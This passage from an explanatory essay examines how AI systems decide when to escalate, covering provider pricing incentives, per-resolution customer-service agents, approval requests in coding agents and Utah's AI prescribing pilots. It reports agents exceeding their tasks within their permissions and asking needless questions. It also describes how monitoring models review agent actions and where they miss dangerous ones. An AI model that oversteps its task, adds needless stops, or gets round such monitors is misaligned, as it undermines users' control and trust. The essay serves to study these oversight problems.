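| Enterprise and Edu | The user chooses a level, except in workspaces with special medical routing |

Most users therefore have to judge for themselves whether a question needs more thought, like patients who can go straight to a specialist, and many may not do so. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% after the GPT-5 launch, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. The router probably accounts for much of the rise among free users. Plus users could also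 select the reasoning model themselves, so their increase is weaker evidence of the router's effect.

OpenAI still controls how much reasoning each level provides. In January and February 2026 it twice reduced the standard thinking time, saying that users preferred faster responses. In January it also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, so users who had chosen that setting got less reasoning until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

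### What a flat subscription predicts

Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for the stronger model out of a fixed income, much as an English fundholder paid for operations. A wrong answer costs the provider money only if it makes the user more likely to cancel.

The earlier formula for a gatekeeper's own threshold shows how much this matters. Suppose an answer costs half a cent from the fast model and 5 cents from the reasoning model, which is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs $2, mostly in the user's wasted time. The table also includes a provider that charges per token at 25% above its costs.

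| How the provider earns money | Share of error costs it bears | Its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | 1% | −1.30 (it never escalates) |
| Flat subscription | 5% | 0.50 |
| Flat subscription | 10% | 0.73 |
| Charge per token | 5% | 1.06 (it always escalates) |
| For comparison, the best threshold | | 0.93 |

The formula therefore predicts that a provider charging a flat subscription will pass too few questions to its stronger model, especially when users are unlikely to leave. The provider may also set quotas or shorten the time its models spend reasoning.

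Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, adds the user's response to a wrong answer. In this model, the subscriber can either try again or give up. Each attempt uses the provider's computing and the user's time. If the user gives up, the provider's expected income also falls by *P*, because the user may cancel.

When both AI models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The provider prefers the model with the lower cost per success, while the user prefers the one with the shorter total wait. Suppose a standard model succeeds on 50% of attempts, and each attempt costs 1 cent and takes 40 seconds, including the time to check the answer. A reasoning model succeeds on 90% of attempts, and each costs 6 cents and takes 60 seconds.

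| | Provider's cost per success | User's time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2 cents | 80 seconds |
| Reasoning model | 6.7 cents | 67 seconds |

The provider uses the standard model, though the user would be better off with the other. Mahmood calls the user's loss the "misalignment gap".

When neither model is worth the wait, the user gives up after one failure. The provider then uses the reasoning model only if *P* is greater than the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. Here, that threshold is 5 cents ÷ 0.4, or 12.5 cents. This is the earlier threshold formula in another form, with *P* as the part of an error's cost that the provider bears.

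If *P* is below 2 cents, the lowest cost per success, the provider can save money by making its models slower. Suppose *P* is 1 cent. A patient user costs the provider an average of 2 cents before getting a right answer. A user who gives up after one failure because the service is so slow costs only 1.5 cents (1 cent of computing plus half of *P*). Mahmood describes this as a hidden price increase. The example shows what a provider could gain by slowing its models, but is not evidence that any provider does so.

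Mahmood also finds that cascades are rarely the provider's best choice. This result assumes that a model's chance of success stays the same after each failure. In practice, a failure often suggests that a question is hard, which makes escalating it more useful. The analysis also assumes that users know how the provider routes their questions, but providers usually keep this hidden.

Mahmood suggests that users could protect themselves by cancelling more readily or choosing their own model, and that providers could offer guarantees. ChatGPT now relies mainly on users to choose the model, which helps only those who recognise when a question is hard.

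### What charging per token predicts

A provider that charges per token usually earns more when a model does more work. Developers who pay this way can often choose the model themselves, so the provider's main way to earn more from them is to make the model reason for longer.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user and the provider charges 25% more than its costs. The provider's model is 70% accurate and costs $0.25 to run with little reasoning, but more reasoning raises its accuracy to 90% and its cost to $1.

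| | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| More reasoning | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The provider earns about 19 cents more by choosing more reasoning, but the user loses 54 cents. The user stays because the only competitor offers even less, a gain of at most about 38 cents. If the competitor offered 60 cents, the first provider would have to use less reasoning to keep the customer. Competition therefore limits the waste but does not always remove it. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the market could be up to 19% inefficient.

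One proposal is an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the second-best bidder, so providers no longer profit from unnecessary reasoning. The buyer would still need to check that the winner delivers the quality it promised.

Charging per token also gives providers a reason to overstate how many tokens they used, which users can't easily check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) recommends charging per character instead.

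ChatGPT's Business plan combines the two payment methods. Customers pay for a seat with a reasoning allowance, and automatic reasoning can use up that allowance even when the user has selected the fastest setting. A workspace that reaches a limit may be able to buy credits for further use. Within the allowance, OpenAI has a reason to escalate too little, but once a customer starts buying credits, more escalations could bring it income. Customers can change the automatic setting.

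### Whether cost explains OpenAI's decisions

Some of OpenAI's decisions match what the theory predicts for a flat subscription. It limited the use of reasoning models, shortened their thinking time and removed automatic switching first for users who paid little or nothing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the December 2025 change as a way to save money, while OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice".

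Other decisions fit the prediction less well. The original router greatly increased the use of reasoning among free users, which must have cost OpenAI more per question. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* argued at the time that the router both saved money on some questions and gave many people their first experience of a reasoning model. According to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*, automatic switches to reasoning did not count towards subscribers' allowances in August 2026, so OpenAI bore the cost of those switches.

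Retiring the router could save OpenAI money and give users the speed and control they asked for, so the decision alone doesn't show why OpenAI made it. Better evidence would be a record of how OpenAI set the router's threshold, and whether that threshold changed when computing became scarce or users got more wrong answers.

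## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

OpenAI collects a subscriber's monthly fee whether or not ChatGPT's answers help. Many sellers of customer-service AI now charge per resolved conversation instead, and usually charge nothing when the AI hands a case to a human.

Fin, an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Salesforce (2026), which sells a rival agent, announced in June that it would buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. The deal had closed by 10 September, according to Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*. OpenAI has also started to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, published in August 2026. In a survey of 830 software buyers from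 the first half of the year, 18.7% of enterprises used some form of outcome-based pricing, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*

With the phone company's costs, a $0.99 fee lowered the vendor's threshold from 94.1% to 78%. That calculation assumed the vendor earns the fee on every question it keeps, but in real contracts the fee depends on how the conversation ends.

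### What Fin counts as a resolution

Under Fin's current terms, a conversation can count as resolved only if Fin has given an actual answer, not just replied to a greeting. The customer must then either confirm that the answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks", or leave without asking for more help. Fin calls the second case an "assumed resolution", which takes only 24 hours of silence. The terms explicitly include customers who are frustrated with an answer and just leave, with a charge of $0.99. Fin advises businesses to reduce such cases by setting rules that escalate the conversation when Fin detects frustration.

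Fin cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The terms cover only returns to the same conversation, so if a customer gives up on the chat and phones instead, the chat may still count as resolved.

Most handovers are free. Fin charges nothing when a customer asks for a human or shows frustration, or when one of the business's general escalation rules applies. But it charges $0.99 when a handover comes at the end of a "Procedure", a set of instructions that the business has written. Suppose the phone company wants a human to see all 1,000 fraud reports it receives each month. The handovers are free if it writes this as a general rule, but cost $990 if it makes them the last step of a Procedure. The Procedure may be worth the money if Fin collects useful details first. It also removes any financial reason for Fin to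 keep these cases, because Fin earns as much by passing them on.

For sales enquiries, passing a case on can pay far better than answering it. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin charges $9.99 when it finds that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and routes that person onwards, for example to a call with the sales team.

Sher also describes an exception to the rule that a business doesn't pay when a customer asks for a human. The business can have Fin collect information before handing the customer over. If the customer stops replying during that step, the conversation still counts as resolved and the business pays.

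### How Salesforce and Zendesk define success

Salesforce introduced per-resolution pricing for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026. Zendesk, another large seller of customer-service software, has charged this way since August 2024. The table compares Fin with the Help Agent and with Zendesk's existing plans.

| | Fin | Salesforce | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | $2 | $1.50 if bought in advance, otherwise $2 |
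| Silence that can count as success | 24 hours | 2 hours in a chat, 10 minutes on a call | 72 hours, followed by an AI check |
| Charge when a human takes over | Usually none | None, unless the customer's final feedback is positive | None |

In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje gave Martin the company's definition of a resolved conversation. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without going to a human or give explicitly positive feedback. A business could therefore pay for a conversation that a human had to finish, if the customer said the AI had been helpful.

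Salesforce's announcement says there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's rules, this is true only if the customer says they are unhappy. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce cannot see why a customer leaves. If that customer has exchanged enough messages and leaves without comment, the conversation counts as a success.

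Zendesk applies a stricter test when the customer stops replying. After 72 hours without a reply, it uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the AI dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges for the cases that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". It has used an AI check since 2024, though under its original rules a reply that included a help article could count as a resolution even if the customer never opened the article.

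Some errors take longer to show than any of these waiting periods. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer on Monday that a refund will arrive within a week, she won't find out until the following Monday. By then, all three vendors may have counted the conversation as a success. The NHS has the same difficulty when it counts a referral as diverted because a specialist replied with advice.

In November 2026, Zendesk announced a different arrangement called Zendesk Unlimited. The plan charges from $0.99 for each customer issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", and from $0.15 for each completed back-office task (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*). It is in early access, and the older plans remain on sale. Zendesk evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness, so the seller still judges whether it has earned its fee.

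Under this plan, Zendesk may lose no money by handing a case over, because it can still collect the $0.99 when a human finishes it. If the human is as likely as the AI to resolve the case, Zendesk would save a little on computing by passing it on, while the business would pay both the fee and its employee. Zendesk's incentive is then close to the vendor's under the flat fee in the phone company example, where the vendor did best by escalating everything.

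Salesforce earlier charged $2 for every conversation, so escalating did not reduce its income. With the Help Agent, it usually loses the $2 when a conversation is escalated.

### How the fee can affect the AI's decisions

The business that buys an AI agent can write its own escalation rules, but the vendor chooses the model, designs its default behaviour and decides how readily it asks a clarifying question before answering. Fin's terms give its vendor a reason to favour answering straight away, because the vendor earns $0.99 if a customer leaves after an answer but nothing if the customer leaves after a clarifying question.

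Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right if it answers immediately and 90% if it first asks the customer for a missing detail. When it asks, 15% of customers leave. When it gives a wrong answer, 40% of customers leave without complaining, because they believe the answer or have given up, and the other 60% ask for more help and reach a human.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Answer at once | Ask first |
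|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 765 |
| Wrong answers that customers let pass | 120 | 34 |
| Wrong answers followed by a request for help | 180 | 51 |
| Customers who leave before getting an answer | 0 | 150 |
| Vendor's fees at $0.99 | $812 | $791 |

Asking first produces 65 more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, but the vendor earns $21 less. The business might still prefer an agent that answers without asking if it badly wants to keep the 150 customers who leave when asked. At $200 per error, it probably wouldn't.

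A check like Zendesk's can reverse the incentive. Suppose it rejects three-quarters of the wrong answers that customers don't challenge, along with 5% of the right ones. The vendor then collects 695 fees if its model answers at once and 735 if it asks first. This works only if the check is good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and it has access only to the text of the conversation. It might detect that a reply ignored half the question, but it is less likely to detect that a clear, polite explanation of a roaming charge is wrong.

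The check's threshold also matters, because a vendor that runs its own check earns more if the threshold is lenient, just as it earns more if its front-line model escalates less readily.

The definition of success can also influence which models a vendor builds. Salesforce advertises the resolution rate of Apex, the model behind Fin, as industry-leading. If a developer chose between models by that rate alone, a wrong answer that nobody challenged would score the same as a right one, and an escalation would score nothing. This would reward guessing even more than ordinary tests of language models, because some wrong answers would earn full marks.

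The fee also gives the vendor a reason to make the human option less visible, because the vendor usually loses its $0.99 or $2 when a customer finds it. The business may want this too, at least in the short run, since each conversation that reaches its staff costs it $8 in the phone company example. The customer has no say in the contract between the vendor and the business.

By default, Salesforce's phone agent transfers callers as soon as they ask for a human, according to Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff*. A business can instead require the caller to give an email address, or the agent to open a case, before the transfer. Salesforce says this makes the agent a "high-level gatekeeper" and gives staff the background along with the call. But callers can give up at each extra step, and a vendor that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops responding may then collect its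 fee.

### What holds vendors back

A vendor that keeps too many cases risks losing the client. Suppose a business pays for 10,000 Fin resolutions a month, or about $119,000 a year, and Fin should have passed 500 of those monthly cases to a person. Those 500 bring in about $5,900 a year. If keeping them raises the chance that the business leaves at the end of the year by more than five percentage points, the vendor's expected loss in the next year's income is greater than what it gained.

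This should be a strong deterrent, provided that the business finds out about the wrong answers. Staff see a wrong answer in their queue if the customer challenges it. Otherwise, the business sees only a resolved conversation and perhaps, much later, the loss of the customer.

A business can look for wrong answers among the resolutions it paid for. Sher explains how Fin's clients can find each conversation they were charged for. Zendesk lets its clients trace charges to individual tickets and shows why it put a conversation in a particular category. Raje told Martin that Salesforce can supply full transcripts if a client disputes a charge. In the example above, where the model answers at once, 120 of the 820 resolutions are wrong. An employee who read 200 of them at random would come across about 29 wrong answers, though some would look right. To catch those, the business would have to compare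 the chats with its other records, such as which customers phoned about the same bill within a month.

The headline resolution rate is easy to read but can mislead. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) changed how it calculates the share of conversations that its AI resolves. The old rate counted only verified resolutions, and the new one also counts contained resolutions that did not pass verification. If a business has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified resolutions and 200 are contained but unverified, its reported rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in the service. Zendesk told clients to expect an increase, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. A manager who relied on the headline rate in this example would think the AI resolved 50% more conversations than the business pays for.

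Some vendors' fees depend on how customers respond. Fin loses its fee when a customer returns to the conversation, and Salesforce does when the final feedback is negative. These conditions only work if customers respond, and one who has already decided to switch phone companies has little reason to rate the chatbot.

Competition may help, since vendors argue publicly about what they should charge for. Zendesk, in its marketing, criticises companies that charge for "a conversation that simply ends". Large buyers can also negotiate. Mansfield, at the consultancy UpperEdge, says Salesforce sells resolutions in packs with a minimum purchase of 1,000, and advises businesses to negotiate price, discounts and protection against increases at renewal.

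Buyers could also negotiate the definition of "resolved". CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent* quotes the consultant Bill Staikos, who supports paying for completed work but asks who defines the term when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* also asks who audits the value. A contract could, for example, pay nothing when a customer stops replying, or pay half at first and the rest after 30 days if the customer has not contacted the business again. Either would lower the vendor's income, so the price per resolution would probably rise.

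### What happens to customers who reach a human

Vendors publish resolution rates more readily than escalation rates. Salesforce says its AI has handled 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site and resolved 70% of them. The other 30% are not necessarily escalations, because some customers may have given up. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that AI resolves 80% to 90% of support requests at its most advanced clients, and that the rest go to humans. Those clients are not typical, and the two companies define success differently, so the figures do not show that Zendesk's AI is better.

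A large experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, provides better evidence on what escalation does for customers. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes the study, by Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and colleagues. For 17 days in August 2024, 345 randomly chosen service workers handled all their chats themselves. Another 302 supervised an AI agent that handled the chats judged suitable for it, and handled the rest themselves. In total, the workers and the AI handled 680,676 chats.

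The system classified fewer than 10% of chats as suitable for the AI. An algorithm monitored these chats and flagged any that seemed likely to fail, so that the worker could take over. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

The AI made service faster but no better overall. Customers were no happier with the chats it was allowed to handle, even though these were faster. The chats it didn't handle became slightly faster and received higher ratings. Supervising an AI on simple requests may have left workers more time for other requests.

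The result of an escalation depended on its cause. When a question was beyond the AI's abilities, the worker took a little longer but kept up the quality of service. When the algorithm had detected frustration or scepticism, the outcome was generally bad. According to Lu, angry customers are hard to win back, and workers try less hard because they know this.

Part of this difference may come from the customers themselves. The experiment randomly assigned workers but not frustration, so customers with infuriating problems might have been unhappy even if a human had helped them from the start. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about a common handover rule. By default, Fin escalates when a customer asks for a human or shows frustration, but once a customer is frustrated, a human may be able to do little. An agent that escalated when it first doubted its answer would pass on more customers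 who were still calm, but its vendor would lose more fees.

Kagan, Hathaway and Dada found in experiments that people dislike having to go through a chatbot before reaching a human. In a Zendesk survey, 84% of consumers said that human help should always be available. Salesforce promises that its Help Agent passes the full context to staff when it escalates, which should spare customers the "cold" transfers they dislike. Salesforce usually earns nothing for these escalations, whereas Fin charges for Procedure handoffs, so it is paid for preparing a case as well as for closing one.

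None of these figures isolates the effect of pricing on escalation. The Taobao experiment compared workers with and without an AI agent, not different ways of paying for one, and the vendors' resolution rates come from clients who differ in many other respects. A direct test would randomly assign businesses to pay per conversation or per resolution, then compare how often the same model escalated similar questions. Salesforce has charged $2 per conversation and $2 per resolution, so its records could at least provide a rough comparison. That comparison would need to account for businesses having chosen their plan, as fundholding practices did in England, and for the Help Agent being a newer product.

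### Rights to reach a human

The law can limit how hard a business makes it to reach its staff, but the main European rights are narrow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This could help someone refused a loan by a computer, but it would not normally help someone given a wrong explanation of a phone bill.

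A newer EU law, Directive 2023/2673, deals with chatbots more directly. It covers financial services sold at a distance, and member states had to apply it from June 2026. If a seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A bank that made customers answer a long series of questions before transferring them could find the practice hard to defend, but the directive doesn't apply to a phone company's billing chat.

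## Coding agents that ask their users for approval

A coding agent, which writes software by editing files and running commands, usually escalates a single decision and then carries on working, whereas a customer-service agent hands the whole conversation to an employee. The coding agent's user fills the role of the specialist in a medical referral. The agent may well be the better programmer, but the user knows what the work is for and how much damage would be acceptable. Each escalation mainly takes up the user's attention.

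A coding agent may put a decision to its user because a fixed rule requires it or because the agent chooses to ask. A fixed rule stops the agent before certain kinds of action, however confident the model is. In its manual mode, for example, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An agent might choose to ask because it can't tell which of two databases the user meant.

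### How often agents ask and users interrupt

The largest study of this behaviour is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, published in February 2026. It draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. The researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

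Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on harder tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and requests for approval made up 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

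People with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary.

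Anthropic acknowledges two other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have differed from casual users from the start.

The counts also do not show whether Claude asks at the right moments. Anthropic says Claude may ask needless questions and miss necessary ones. A model that asks more on harder tasks has some sense of its own limits, but to measure how well it tells necessary questions from needless ones, researchers would have to work out whether the user's answer would have changed the result, both when the model asked and when it didn't. The study covers only one company's models, mostly in software, where users can check work by running it.

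Independent data differ from Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes gathering test results. The volunteers were also early adopters working on public projects.

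Users in that dataset corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. Some, but not all, of these corrections point to missed escalations. When an edit is easy to undo, letting the agent try and then correcting it can take less of the user's time than answering a question first.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve nearly every request that a fixed rule triggers. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a one-week sample, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked for approval before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

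These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if only 3% of requests are for something the user doesn't want, a perfect reviewer will still approve 97%. A better test of carelessness is to plant a bad request and see which users notice it.

Anthropic paid for a test of how well people review a coding agent's approval requests, using 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real project. Anthropic also sells the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

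Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain why they missed so many, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six.

The requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they have come to trust the agent.

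Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

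### How needless requests let errors through

In the threshold formula, a long queue raises *c*, the cost of using the specialist. If the reviewer gets tired, each needless request also lowers *q*, the specialist's accuracy, on later requests.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which five are harmful. Suppose also that its user catches 90% of harmful actions when the agent asks for approval 10 times a day, but only 50% when it asks 100 times.

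| What the user reviews | Harmful actions among them | Caught | Approved by mistake | Never reviewed | Total that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 that look riskiest | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| All 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 chosen at random | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.55 |

If the agent asks about everything, the user is asked about one more harmful action but mistakenly approves 2.5 a day instead of 0.4. The 90 extra requests therefore make the system less safe as well as more annoying.

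The last row shows why cutting requests isn't enough by itself. Let *g* be the share of harmful actions that reach the user and *r* the share of those that the user catches. Review stops *g* × *r* of all harmful actions, which is 72% in the first row, 50% in the second and 9% in the third. Review stops more with ten requests than with 100 only if the ten include more than 56% of the harmful actions (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A company that cuts requests needs good discrimination between harmful and harmless actions to decide which requests to keep.

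Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. The best setting escalated 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones went ahead. The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people.

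Even if fewer requests had kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were at the start, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Catching more would probably take clearer requests or a different reviewer.

### How companies cut the number of requests in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon now use a second model to check many of the actions that users used to approve, and it passes only a few to the user. This model is a second gatekeeper, like the hospital teams in England that review GPs' referrals.

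OpenAI added this to its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. Amazon's engineers published similar percentages for a week of internal use of Kiro, and the table converts them to the same scale.

| Of 10,000 actions | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by fixed limits or rules | 9,280 | About 7,000 |
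| Reviewed by a second model | 720 | About 3,000 |
| Blocked by that model | 7 | Fewer than 30 |
| Passed to the user after that review | 3 | About 60 |

Under the old system, all 720 of the Codex actions would have interrupted the user. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Kiro's reviewing model can also pass a case directly to the user when it can't determine whether an action is safe.

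Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions in August. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first blocks. In Anthropic's early tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

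The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. In medicine, by contrast, the specialist depends on the GP's letter. Anthropic accepts that, without the explanations, the reviewing model sometimes can't tell where the agent got a piece of information.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

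Kiro charges a user's plan for each action the reviewing model checks, while Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for its check in August. A charge per review gives users a small reason to turn approvals off altogether. In Amazon's sample, users had already turned them off at the start of 13.4% of Kiro sessions.

Anthropic's programmers have applied the same idea to finished code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that sorts each change by risk and decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Between June and September, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes.

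### Fixed rules or the agent's judgement

A fixed rule of always asking makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an interruption costs the user $2 of time. If a bad edit costs $10 to reverse, and the user always decides correctly, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure. If the action could destroy records worth $20,000, it should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure. Checking that the agent is wrong only once in 10,000 cases when it is 99.99% sure would take tens of thousands of similar cases. Always asking costs at most $2 each time and doesn't depend on the agent's calibration.

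Agents also showed little sign of adjusting to the stakes by themselves in the *AgentAbstain* tests. Anthropic's reviewing model had a related weakness. In most of the misses the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

Such a rule needn't produce many requests. Anthropic estimated that only eight in every 1,000 actions by other companies' agents were irreversible, whereas Kiro used to ask about 158 in every 1,000. The figures come from different products, and Claude made the estimate, but the gap is wide. It is harder to write a rule that recognises irreversible actions, since the effect of a command isn't always clear from its text.

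But a rule about types of action can't show whether an agent has misunderstood the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that agents could exceed the task while staying within their permissions. In these cases, either the agent has to notice its own doubt or the user has to notice the error. Developers wanted checks based on both the type of action and the agent's doubt: 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

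Users also seem to engage more with plans than with requests to approve a single action. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single-action requests. Many plan rejections are probably requests for changes unrelated to safety, but they show that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Approving a plan replaces many such requests with one, though the user then needs some other protection in case the agent departs from the plan.

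A company can require more than a click to approve the most dangerous actions. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems.

In its February study, Anthropic argued against laws that would require a human to approve every action, saying such laws would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its later experiment supports the argument, since most testers approved the dangerous command. The experiment is weaker evidence against requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions, because it didn't test rare requests that clearly explained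 what could go wrong.

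## Utah's AI prescribers and the doctors behind them

Two pilots in Utah start by requiring a human to approve every decision, the kind of rule that Anthropic opposed for coding agents, and then loosen the requirement in stages. In January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic began renewing patients' prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. In October Nolla Health launched an AI that issues new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots the AI acts as the gatekeeper, and the physician who takes over difficult cases acts as the specialist.

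### What the state has waived

Prescribing without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax such rules for a supervised trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

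The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The division promises not to take action over the AI's renewals while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The office can end the trial at any time.

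Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance. Nolla's AI treats adults with mild to moderate acne and can choose only from preapproved creams and other topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether software may prescribe at all.

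### When the AI must involve a physician

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI then looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must escalate the case. Otherwise it asks whether the drug is working and checks for side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.

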